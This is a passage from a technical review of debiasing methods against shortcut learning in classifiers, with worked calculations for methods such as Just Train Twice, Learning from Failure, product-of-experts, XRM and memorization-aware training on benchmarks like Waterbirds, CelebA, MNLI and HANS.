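$$\text{enrichment}(g) = \frac{P(g \mid E)}{P(g)} = \frac{P(E \mid g)}{P(E)}$$

The second form is often easier to interpret. It is the first model's error rate on the group divided by its error rate on all training examples. On Waterbirds, the enrichment was 15.92 for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land.

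The third figure is unexpected because waterbirds on water are aligned examples, which a model that relied on the background should have classified correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest class imbalance as the reason, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Blond women in CelebA, who are also aligned examples of a rare class, had an enrichment of 5.42.

### Waterbirds, worked through

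The counts below are estimates of how many images of each kind were in the Waterbirds error set. They are based on rounded published percentages and could be off by an image or two.

A recall of 87.5% means that 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land were in the error set. If those 49 made up 19.1% of the error set, it had about 257 examples. Multiplying 257 by each group's share of the training data and by its enrichment gives about 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. Adding the 49 waterbirds on land gives 258, which is one too many. The most likely correction is 68 landbirds on water, because Liu and colleagues seem to have calculated enrichment from rounded percentages, and doing the same with 68 gives exactly their enrichment of 6.97.

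With λ = 100, each error counts 100 times and every other image once. For example, the 56 waterbirds on land include 49 errors, so their total weight is 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907.

| Group | Images | In the error set | Total weight | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
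| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| All | 4,795 | 257 | 30,238 | 100% | 100% |

About 140 of the 257 errors, or 54%, are aligned examples. The error set contains only 117 of the 240 counterexamples. Its Jaccard index, the measure that Qiu and colleagues used, is therefore 117/380, or 0.31. They considered methods that stayed below 0.5 on their hard datasets to have failed, but here a score of 0.31 on an easy dataset accompanied a 14-point gain in worst-group accuracy.

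The first model classified 63% of the landbirds on water correctly, so it was clearly not relying on the background alone. It was also biased toward the common class, missing 185 of the 1,113 waterbirds (17%) but only 72 of the 3,682 landbirds (2%).

Upweighting gives the 257 errors, which are 5% of the images, 85% of the weight in the final model's training data. AdaBoost always gives the misclassified examples half of the total weight, which here would require a factor of only about 18.

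This changes what the background reveals about the label:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds among images with a water background | 85% | 68% |
| Waterbirds among images with a land background | 1.6% | 56% |
| Waterbirds among all images | 23% | 64% |

Upweighting reduces the difference between the two backgrounds in how often they appear with a waterbird from 84 percentage points to 12. A model given only the background would now be most accurate if it always answered "waterbird", so the shortcut is almost useless.

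But the proportion of waterbirds in the data has almost tripled, and this has little to do with the shortcut. If the first model had misclassified exactly the 240 counterexamples, as intended, upweighting them would have left waterbirds at 23% of the data for any λ, because counterexamples make up 5% of both the waterbirds and the landbirds. The change in class balance comes from the errors on aligned examples, mainly the 136 waterbirds on water.

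Those apparent mistakes seem to help. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight counterexamples alone, and the final model reached only 75.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 57.2% on that of CelebA. Just Train Twice, with its much less accurate selection, reached 86.7% and 81.1%. And when they took the waterbirds on water out of the error set, worst-group accuracy fell. (They did not tune the upweight factor again for that second test, so it may exaggerate the effect.)

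A newer relative of the method handles class balance separately. Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, trains a network with ERM and then retrains only its last layer, on examples that it held back from the first run. Each of these examples has the weight

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label, γ sets how strongly the weights favor examples on which that probability is low, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in the class. The factor β evens out the classes and the exponential emphasizes hard examples, whereas in Just Train Twice λ has to do both. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute AFR's gains mainly to the fact that these weights bring the groups closer to equal size, without anyone having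 labeled them.

### The other three error sets

The same arithmetic gives a different result for each of the other datasets. These results are also reconstructed from rounded figures, using the group counts from Idrissi and colleagues.

On CivilComments, the error set was roughly the set of toxic comments. The enrichment was between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments about each of the eight identities, and between 0.03 and 0.09 for non-toxic ones. Since the first model misclassified about 11.3% of all training examples, it must have missed around 96% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and misclassified at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones, which means it labeled nearly everything non-toxic. This may be because it had hardly trained. Liu and colleagues used plain SGD for the first model on the text datasets, after finding that it led to better final models than AdamW, the variant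 of Adam they used to train the final model.

Toxic comments make up 11.3% of the data, so the error set was also about the size of the whole toxic class. Upweighting it by a factor of 6 raised the toxic share of the data to just over 40%, which is close to what class balancing would do. Liu and colleagues caution that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. The method had its best result on CivilComments, where it closed 95% of the gap, apparently without using any information about which comments were exceptions to the shortcut.

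On CelebA, the first model misclassified about 14,000 photographs. Some 76% of them show blond women, 13% men who are not blond and 9% blond men. If blond women and non-blond men count as the aligned examples, then about 89% of the error set is aligned. After upweighting by a factor of 50, the proportions are roughly as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blond among women | 24% | 88% |
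| Blond among men | 2% | 29% |
| Blond among all photographs | 15% | 72% |

Measured by the odds ratio, the link between gender and hair color is no weaker after reweighting. The odds that a woman is blond were about 15 times a man's in the original data and are about 17 times in the reweighted data. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, probably because blond hair also became much more common among men. A network trained on the reweighted data could still use gender as a clue while needing far less evidence to label a man as blond. It would also wrongly label more people as blond, which fits the large drop in average accuracy.

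On MultiNLI, the first model got about 30% of the training pairs wrong. Around 96% of these had no negation word, so most of the errors were ordinary difficulties with the task. Upweighting all the errors by a factor of 6 still weakened the shortcut. Contradictions fell from 76% to about 53% of the pairs with a negation word, and rose from 30% to about 36% of the pairs without one. The three classes were balanced before upweighting, and that balance changed only slightly.

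MultiNLI is the closest of the four datasets to a test of the method without class imbalance. Worst-group accuracy rose by 4.7 points on it, the smallest gain of the four. Much of the benefit on the other datasets may have come from rebalancing the classes, but the MultiNLI error set was also the least accurate at finding the worst group, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

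## Training a biased model alongside the main one

Just Train Twice depends on stopping the first model's training when it has learned the shortcut but not much else. In Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues instead change the first model's loss so that the model keeps relying on the shortcut throughout training. They also train both models at the same time, so "first model" here means the one whose errors set the weights.

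### Learning from Failure

At each step the algorithm draws a batch of examples and does three things:

1. It updates the first model on the batch, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy.
2. It computes a weight for each example from the two models' current losses.
3. It updates the final model on the same batch, multiplying each example's ordinary loss by its weight.

The ordinary loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The generalized version and its gradient are

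$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{GCE}(p) = p^{q}\,\nabla(-\log p)$$

The parameter q lies between 0 and 1, and the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0. For larger q, the factor $p^q$ shrinks every example's gradient, especially where p is small. The table shows how strongly a single example pushes up the network's raw score for the correct label under each loss, with q = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues used.

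| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

On Colored MNIST, an untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. Once it starts to use color, p, the probability it gives the correct digit, rises on aligned examples and falls on counterexamples. Under cross-entropy, each counterexample then influences the network more than any aligned example in the batch does, and the counterexamples eventually force the network to learn the shapes of the digits. Under the generalized loss, their influence fades, while that of the aligned examples grows until p reaches about 0.41. So the generalized loss favors easy examples only compared with cross-entropy, and the examples that the network is just beginning to get right influence it most.

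Nam and colleagues took this loss from work on mislabeled training data, where the aim is to keep a network from fitting wrong labels. They use it to keep the biased model from fitting the counterexamples.

The weight in step 2 is the relative difficulty of the example:

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

Here $\ell_B$ is the cross-entropy of the first (biased) model on the example and $\ell_D$ is that of the final (debiased) model. Suppose that partway through training, the first model gives the correct label of an aligned example a probability of 0.99 and the final model gives it 0.70. The losses are 0.010 and 0.357, and the weight is 0.010/0.367, or about 0.03. If the two probabilities for a counterexample are 0.02 and 0.40, the losses are 3.91 and 0.92. Its weight is then 3.91/4.83, or 0.81, so it is weighted about 30 times as heavily as the aligned example.

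If every example had one of these two weights, the counterexamples would hold about 61% of the total weight in a dataset that is 95% aligned, but only 13% in one that is 99.5% aligned. Nobody has to choose an upweight factor, and the weights change as the models do. (To steady them, Nam and colleagues use a moving average of each example's losses.)

The results on Colored MNIST, on test images in which color does not predict the digit, were as follows:

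| Aligned share of training data | Counterexamples | ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

On test counterexamples alone, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 85.8% in the 95% case and from 28.2% to 63.5% in the 99.5% case. The method beat group DRO even though group DRO had the group labels. Group DRO minimizes loss on the worst group, whereas the accuracy reported here is an average. Ten digits and ten colors also make 100 groups, so in the 99.5% case each of the 90 counterexample groups has only three or four training images.

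All of the gain depended on the first model's special loss. With 99% of the examples aligned, Learning from Failure scored 74.0%, while a version that used ordinary cross-entropy for that model scored 49.9%, about the same as ERM. If both networks learn the same things at the same pace, their losses are similar on every example, so all the weights are near one half.

On CelebA, accuracy on hair color, averaged over the four groups, rose from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to group DRO's 85.4%. Nam and colleagues also built a dataset of photographs of six activities, such as climbing and fishing. They put images with a typical setting (climbing on a rock wall, for example) in the training set and the rest in the test set. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%. This is puzzling because a training set built that way should contain hardly any counterexamples to upweight. Nam and colleagues credit the emphasis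 on relatively hard images, which suggests the method can help for reasons other than finding exceptions to a shortcut.

### When the first model is not biased enough

The generalized loss reduces the influence of counterexamples on the first model but does not eliminate it. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared the first model of Learning from Failure, which is trained with this loss, with one trained on labels for the shortcut. The model trained with the generalized loss did better on unbiased test data, so it must have learned some of the core feature, which a first model should avoid. It therefore had lower losses on counterexamples, which then received less weight, and the final model was less accurate.

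Lee and colleagues measured how much counterexamples in the first model's training data hurt the final model. They used the true group labels to remove counterexamples from the first model's data, while the final model kept the full dataset. On a version of Colored MNIST with 1% counterexamples, and with ordinary cross-entropy for the first model, the final model's accuracy was 58.5% when the first model trained on all the counterexamples and 81.6% when it trained on only a fifth of them. Removing four fifths of the aligned examples as well lowered accuracy to 63.2%, so the first model also needs plenty of aligned data.

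Without group labels, Lee and colleagues have to guess which examples to remove. They train five networks with different random starting weights for 1,000 steps each, while the main run takes 50,000. Each network flags every example whose correct label it gives a probability below 0.99. If at least three of the five flag an example, the biased model does not train on it, but the example still gets a weight and the main model learns from it. Lee and colleagues use several networks because a shortcut such as gender consists of many visual clues, and they found that one network may rely mainly on the lips and another on the hairstyle.

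The table gives their results with 1% counterexamples. In the second dataset, the task is to judge a person's age from a photograph, and the shortcut is gender. In the third, the task is to tell dogs from cats, and the shortcut is color.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | With filtering | Aligned examples kept | Counterexamples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.1% | 76.8% | 81.2% | 99.96% | 1.4% |
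| Faces | 61.0% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 24.4% |
| Dogs and cats | 48.1% | 71.7% | 81.5% | 88.6% | 9.5% |
| Activities | 70.6% | 70.2% | 73.4% | 98.4% | 51.4% |

On the face photographs, the filter removes three quarters of the counterexamples, but these are so rare that they make up only about one in eleven of the photographs removed. Selecting aligned examples by mistake gives them extra weight in Just Train Twice, but here it only removes some of the first model's abundant aligned data.

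These accuracies are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy that each run reached, and picking that point in training requires the test labels. The comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute numbers. When 5% of the faces were counterexamples, Learning from Failure scored 79.8%, below ERM's 82.9%, and only the filtered version beat ERM (85.5%).

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, use a simpler weight, $(1-p_B)^q$. This is the focal loss factor computed with the first model's probability, so it does not depend on the final model. In their system, which also learns to reconstruct the images, replacing the relative difficulty weight with this one raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.2% to 71.6% when 0.5% of the examples were counterexamples. When 20% were counterexamples, ordinary training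 scored 94.9%, the focal version 85.2% and Learning from Failure 70.2%. With that many counterexamples the shortcut no longer does much harm, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that it is probably no longer easier to learn than the digit.

### Handicapping the first model on language tasks

With q = 1, the focal weight becomes $1-p_B$, which researchers had already used on language tasks. There they usually bias the first model by limiting what it can learn. Besides the negation-word shortcut, MNLI has a word-overlap shortcut, in which the second sentence tends to follow from the first when the two share most of their words. Their standard test for this shortcut is HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, but the second follows from the first in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctors visited the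 lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that judged by shared words alone would therefore score 50%.

Researchers who already know the shortcut can give the first model only that as input. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave a linear classifier five measures of word overlap between the two sentences. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, likewise restricted the first model to features known to be linked to the shortcut. For a fact-checking task, *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) gives the first model the claim but not the evidence.

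A small model can pick up shortcuts without researchers specifying them in advance. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a language model with 4 million parameters on all of MNLI, alongside a main model with 110 million. The small model reached 67% accuracy and the large one 84%. The researchers then sorted by hand 1,000 training pairs that the small model had got confidently wrong, and most fit two known shortcuts. The small model had answered "contradiction" for 46% of the pairs, nearly all of which had a negation word in the second sentence. It had answered "entailment" for 51%, and in most of those the two sentences shared many words.

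Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, also used small models, including one that represents each sentence as an unordered bag of words. They collected its "forgettable" examples, those it classified correctly at one point and wrongly later, or never classified correctly. Of MNLI's 392,703 training pairs, 63,390 were forgettable. In the full dataset, 31.5% of contradictions contain one of six common negative words, against 10.4% of the other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so the link between negation and contradiction had disappeared. The researchers trained BERT on the full dataset, then for three more epochs on only the forgettable pairs.

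The third handicap is a shortage of data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a full-sized BERT on just 2,000 pairs for three epochs and ran it on the rest of MNLI, so its errors were all on pairs it had not trained on. They chose the number of pairs and epochs so that the model was right on 60% to 70% of these unseen pairs and gave over 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. High confidence matters because a first model with low confidence would give all examples similar weights. One of ten such models, each trained on a different random sample, got stuck at chance level, but this is easy to notice and fix by drawing a new sample.

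### Changing the weights or adding the log-probabilities

A first model's output can enter the final model's training in two ways. One is to multiply the loss on each example by a weight such as $1-p_B$. The other, which goes by the name of product of experts, leaves the weights alone and combines the two models' predictions before computing the loss:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_D + \log p_B), \qquad \ell = -\log \hat p(y)$$

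Here $p_D$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the final and first models give to each label. The softmax makes $\hat p$ the product of these probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Training changes only the final model, which then makes predictions on its own.

Clark and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label c is known, then

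$$p(c \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; p(c \mid \text{rest}) \cdot \frac{p(c \mid \text{shortcut})}{p(c)}$$

When the first model supplies the factor for the shortcut, the final model fits the data best by supplying the factor for the rest. (They drop p(c), which makes no difference when the labels are equally common, as in MNLI.)

Suppose two sentences share all their words, and the first model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The table compares how strongly this pair pushes up the final model's raw score for the correct label when that label is entailment (the aligned case) and when it is contradiction (the counterexample).

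| Final model's probability for the correct label | Case | Ordinary loss | Weight $1-p_B$ | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Aligned | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | Counterexample | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | Aligned | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | Counterexample | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

While the final model gives all labels equal probability, the two methods do nearly the same thing, and the counterexample pushes 9.5 times as hard as the aligned pair under both. The methods differ once the final model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90. Under the weighted loss, the counterexample then pushes only weakly. In the product, contradiction scores 0.90 × 0.05 and entailment scores 0.05 × 0.90. Because these scores are tied, the counterexample keeps pushing until the final model is confident enough to outweigh the first model's error.

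The product also uses information that a single weight leaves out. Clark and colleagues added a token to each MNLI pair that stood for a label that was almost never correct, which ruled out one of the three labels. The first model gave the correct label a probability of about one half on nearly every pair, so the weights were nearly equal. On test data where the token was random, ERM scored 68.1%, reweighting 70.4% and the product 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained on random tokens.

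The product can overcorrect when its independence assumption fails. In another experiment, a second token showed whether the first one was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the final model learned to subtract the first model's expected prediction from its own, and it gave the label suggested by that token an average probability of 22.5% instead of 33%. Clark and colleagues then let the final model learn, for each input, how much of the first model's log-probabilities to add, which fixed the problem in that experiment. On some other tasks, the learned amount shrank toward zero, which brings back ordinary training. To prevent this, they had to add a penalty, whose strength they tuned on the test set.

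Neither approach is better in every case. On HANS, Clark and colleagues got slightly better results from reweighting. When Nam and colleagues replaced their weights with a rule that uses the first model's output to mask the final model's predictions, accuracy on Colored MNIST with 0.5% counterexamples fell from 63.4% to 36.4%, barely above ERM.

### Results on HANS and their cost

The table shows accuracy before and after for BERT, on HANS and on MNLI's ordinary development set.

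| Source | Limit on the first model | Use of its output | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Five overlap measures | Weights | 62.4% → 69.2% | 84.2% → 83.5% |
| Clark and colleagues | Five overlap measures | Product | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.2% → 83.0% |
| Utama and colleagues | 2,000 training pairs | Product | 61.5% → 68.5% | 84.5% → 80.7% |
| Sanh and colleagues | 4 million parameters | Product | 62.4% → 68.8% | 84.5% → 81.4% |
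| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Bag of words | Extra training on forgettable pairs | 62.9% → 70.5% | 84.4% → 83.1% |

Biased models that discovered the shortcut unaided worked about as well on HANS as those designed around it. When used in a product of experts, they lowered accuracy on ordinary data more than the designed ones did, probably because they also reduce the influence of many pairs unrelated to word overlap. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues gave their model extra training on 63,390 random pairs, it reached only 63.6% on HANS, so the choice of pairs matters.

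The average accuracy on HANS combines a gain on one type of sentence pair with a loss on the other. In Sanh and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs where it does. Adding back some of the ordinary loss raised accuracy on the pairs that follow to 94.5%, but lowered it to 41.4% on those that don't, losing about half of the original gain. Utama and colleagues' product of experts also had mixed results on a task of spotting duplicate questions. It raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 17.6 to 69.4 for non-duplicates with scrambled word order, but lowered it from 87.9 to 77.4 for duplicates in the ordinary data.

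To recover some of the lost accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the first model's probabilities during training, so that aligned examples regain some influence. A little flattening raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.2 points and lowered it on HANS by 1.7. When they flattened the probabilities completely by the end of training on the duplicate-question task, performance on the scrambled questions returned to the baseline. The final model evidently learns the shortcut whenever the aligned examples regain their full weight, even late in training.

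The first model has to be weak enough. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the final model got 97% of the HANS pairs right when the second sentence didn't follow from the first, but only 3% when it did. It scored 28% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. A first model that strong classifies most pairs correctly using valid features, and because the two models' predictions are multiplied, training no longer pushes the final model to learn those features. Lee and colleagues' first model had also learned some of the core feature, but on their images this weakened the correction without causing a collapse.

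Both models can also be trained together on language tasks. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains on HANS of 4.4 points with a product of experts and 7.4 with a version of focal loss, with settings chosen on the test set. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) reweights the training examples for both models and reports results close to the baseline when the main model's example weights are removed.

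Better pretraining improved accuracy on HANS at least as much as any of these methods. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk by He (2022), reports that a larger BERT with ordinary but longer training reached 74.1%, and a large RoBERTa, which was pretrained more thoroughly, reached 77.1%. Both models still relied on the few counterexamples in MNLI and did much worse on HANS without them. The talk also gives a reason to interpret HANS results cautiously. BERT was right on only 12.9% of the HANS pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but on 82.5% of similar high-overlap pairs from MNLI, so some of its errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar sentence structures.

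### Larger language models and reward models

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, reran several of these methods under the same conditions. The baseline scored 62.4% on HANS, while a product of experts scored 69.7%, Just Train Twice and the method of Sanh and colleagues both scored 71.8%, and group DRO scored 72.5%. All four methods scored 0.6 to 1.1 points below the baseline on MNLI.

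Their own method uses a small first model to find errors but gives them no extra weight. When the final model processes an example that the first model got right, the method blends its internal representation with that of a random example that has the same label but that the first model got wrong. The second example supplies up to half of the mixture. The method scored 75.6% on HANS and lost only 0.3 points on MNLI. It also helped the largest models they tried, raising HANS accuracy from 70.8% to 77.4% for GPT-2 large and from 78.9% to 84.5% for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the task is classification.

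Researchers have adapted the biased-model idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while it trains on human preferences. These models often give answers higher scores just for being longer. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in models that grade mathematical reasoning, describes Loose Lips Sink Ships, a method that builds a reward model as a product of experts. One expert models what the person wanted, and the other captures the effect of length.

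With the usual preference loss, multiplying two experts' probabilities amounts to adding their scores. Suppose the length expert gives the longer of two answers an 80% chance of being preferred, and the other expert is undecided. The comparison then updates the undecided expert with a weight of 0.2 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.8 if they preferred the shorter one. That expert therefore learns mostly from cases where length does not explain the choice.

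*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) keeps the second model but combines it differently. One model learns to predict the reward model's scores from length, and the reward model then trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = |\rho(r, \hat r)| + \mathcal{L}_{BT}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, $\hat r$ the score predicted from length, and ρ the correlation between them. $\mathcal{L}_{BT}$ is the usual preference loss, which is low when the reward model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the length model can track whatever dependence on length remains. Penalizing the correlation does not upweight any comparisons, and where longer answers really are better, it also works against scoring them higher.

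In both designs, someone has identified length as the shortcut beforehand, as Clark and colleagues did with word overlap. A reward model corrected this way could still reward another surface feature that its developers had not thought to model, such as a confident tone.

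## Held-out mistakes and inferred groups

Most of the methods so far rely on the first model's errors or losses on its own training data, but these disappear if the network memorizes the counterexamples. Utama and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their first model on sentence pairs it had not trained on, and later methods build on the same idea.

### How memorization empties the error set

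In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving every group equal total weight. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test images. They suggest this happens because large networks favor solutions that require little memorization. A network that relies on a strong shortcut has to memorize only the few counterexamples. If the core feature is noisy, relying on it could require more memorization.

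Memorization can also be partial. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM. For landbirds on water, its accuracy was 47.8% on training images and 35.7% on test images. For waterbirds on land, it was 69.6% and 57.0%. Training and test accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points for the aligned groups. Switching off one to three of the network's channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on the counterexample groups, compared with about 2 points on the aligned groups. An error set from this network would include some counterexamples but miss many others.

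Some evidence suggests that memorization itself does harm. In *FairDropout* (2025), Nanfack and Belilovsky reserved a few neurons in one layer for each training example, so that those neurons would hold what the network memorized. On CelebA, the trained network scored about 45% on the worst group with those neurons switched on and about 80% with them off.

### A model with and without memorizable noise

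Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, analyze a simple case in which memorization makes the difference between success and failure. Each input has three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \varepsilon)$$

The core feature $x_y$ is a number centered on the label y, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut $x_a$ is centered on an attribute a, also +1 or −1, which equals the label in most training examples but in only half of the test examples. The factor γ makes the shortcut larger, so the model learns it faster. The noise ε is a list of d random numbers that differ for every example and are unrelated to the label.

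Their theorem concerns a linear classifier trained by ERM with a very small penalty on large weights, as the number of training examples n grows. Training accuracy tends to 100% with or without noise. Test accuracy also tends to 100% without noise, but with noise and a strong enough shortcut, the classifier ends up predicting a for every new input, so it gets every test counterexample wrong.

The reason is easiest to see from the margins. Taking the core feature and the shortcut as exactly y and a, as the proof does, the margins on training example i are

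$$\text{aligned: } w_y + \gamma w_a + m_i, \qquad \text{counterexample: } w_y - \gamma w_a + m_i$$

Here $w_y$ and $w_a$ are the weights on the core feature and the shortcut, and $m_i$ is what the classifier gains by recognizing the example's own noise. Without noise, $m_i$ is zero, so the classifier can fit the counterexamples only if $w_y$ is greater than $\gamma w_a$, in which case it also classifies new counterexamples correctly. With noise, a large $m_i$ can correct each training counterexample individually, but this doesn't help with new examples because their noise is different.

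A rough calculation shows when memorizing takes smaller weights than learning the core feature. With a very small penalty, training in effect picks the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using only the core feature takes $w_y = 1$, for a sum of squared weights of 1. With γ = 5, using only the shortcut takes $w_a = 0.2$, which contributes 0.04 to the sum. But each counterexample then has a margin of −1 and needs an $m_i$ of 2, which adds about 4/d if the noise has variance 1. For 240 counterexamples, as in Waterbirds, the total is about 0.14 with 10,000 noise features and 1.96 with 500. The sum for memorizing is therefore much smaller than the sum for learning the core feature in the first case and larger in the second.

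This suggests that the theorem's conditions are too weak as stated. They require d to be much larger than log n, but not to be large compared with the number of counterexamples.

In Bayat and colleagues' simulations, with 90% of the training examples aligned, the model trained without noise learned the shortcut first and then shifted to the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations, where memorization was also impossible, gave a similar result. When Bayat and colleagues added noise, the model memorized the counterexamples and never shifted. In both cases the model misclassifies no training examples by the end, so only held-out examples can show whether it learned the core feature or memorized the counterexamples.

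### Cross-risk minimization

One way to get *held-out mistakes* for a whole training set is to split it between two networks. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, do this in a method called cross-risk minimization, or XRM:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks. Each network trains only on its own half.
2. At every step, have each network predict the labels of the other's examples. If a prediction is confident, probably replace the example's label with it, and let the other network train on the new label.
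3. Repeat the whole run with about ten different settings, and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Mark an example as a mistake if either network disagrees with its original label.
5. Combine the marks with the labels to form groups, and give these to a method that needs groups, such as group DRO.

In step 2, the probability of replacing the label is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

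where K is the number of classes and p is the probability that the network gives to its predicted label. With two classes this is 2p − 1, which is 0.1 for a prediction made with 55% confidence and 0.9 for one made with 95%. Suppose that one network sees a waterbird on land that it has not trained on and is 95% sure it is a landbird. The label will probably change to "landbird", and the other network will then learn from this image that land means landbird. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

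The purpose is to make the networks worse. ERM already classifies about 60% of Waterbirds' worst group correctly, so the held-out mistakes of two ordinary networks would miss many of the counterexamples. Pezeshki and colleagues report that both the split and the label changes are essential. (The short program printed in their paper overwrites the original labels and then uses the overwritten ones in step 4. Anyone copying it should keep the originals.)

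XRM does not need early stopping. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached about 87% with XRM's groups. With groups from an earlier kind of method, it reached 79% when the first model stopped at exactly the right time and 68% when it did not stop early. XRM's marks also seem cleaner than Just Train Twice's error set, which contained about 136 waterbirds on water. XRM marked none of these, after correcting for the paper's swapped class names, which Idrissi and colleagues also swap. One likely reason is that XRM's loss weights both classes equally.

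However, the inferred groups do not fully replace the true ones. Pezeshki and colleagues also tried cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this gave 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with the true ones. On CivilComments, it gave 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with the true ones.

XRM also assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four colored-digit datasets, two with shape as the core feature and two with color.

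| Core feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Using only the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, less predictive than color | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape, more predictive than color | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Color, less predictive than shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Color, more predictive than shape | 85% | 57% | 85% |

When color was the core feature, ERM already performed as well as possible, and XRM made performance much worse. Each dataset with shape as the core feature has a counterpart with color as the core feature and indistinguishable training data, so a user could not have foreseen the harm from the training data. This is consistent with more general impossibility results.

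### Memorization-aware training

XRM's marks record only whether an example was a mistake. Bayat and colleagues' method, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses the probabilities behind them. It takes the held-out predictions of an XRM pair and trains the final model with the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the final model's raw score for each label and $\bar p$ is a corrected version of the held-out probabilities. This has the same form as the product of experts used on language tasks. The correction is

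$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \sum_{y'} p(y \mid y')\; p_{\text{ho}}(y' \mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{ho}}(y' \mid x)$ is the held-out probability of label y′, and $p(y \mid y')$ is how often the true label is y when the held-out prediction is y′.

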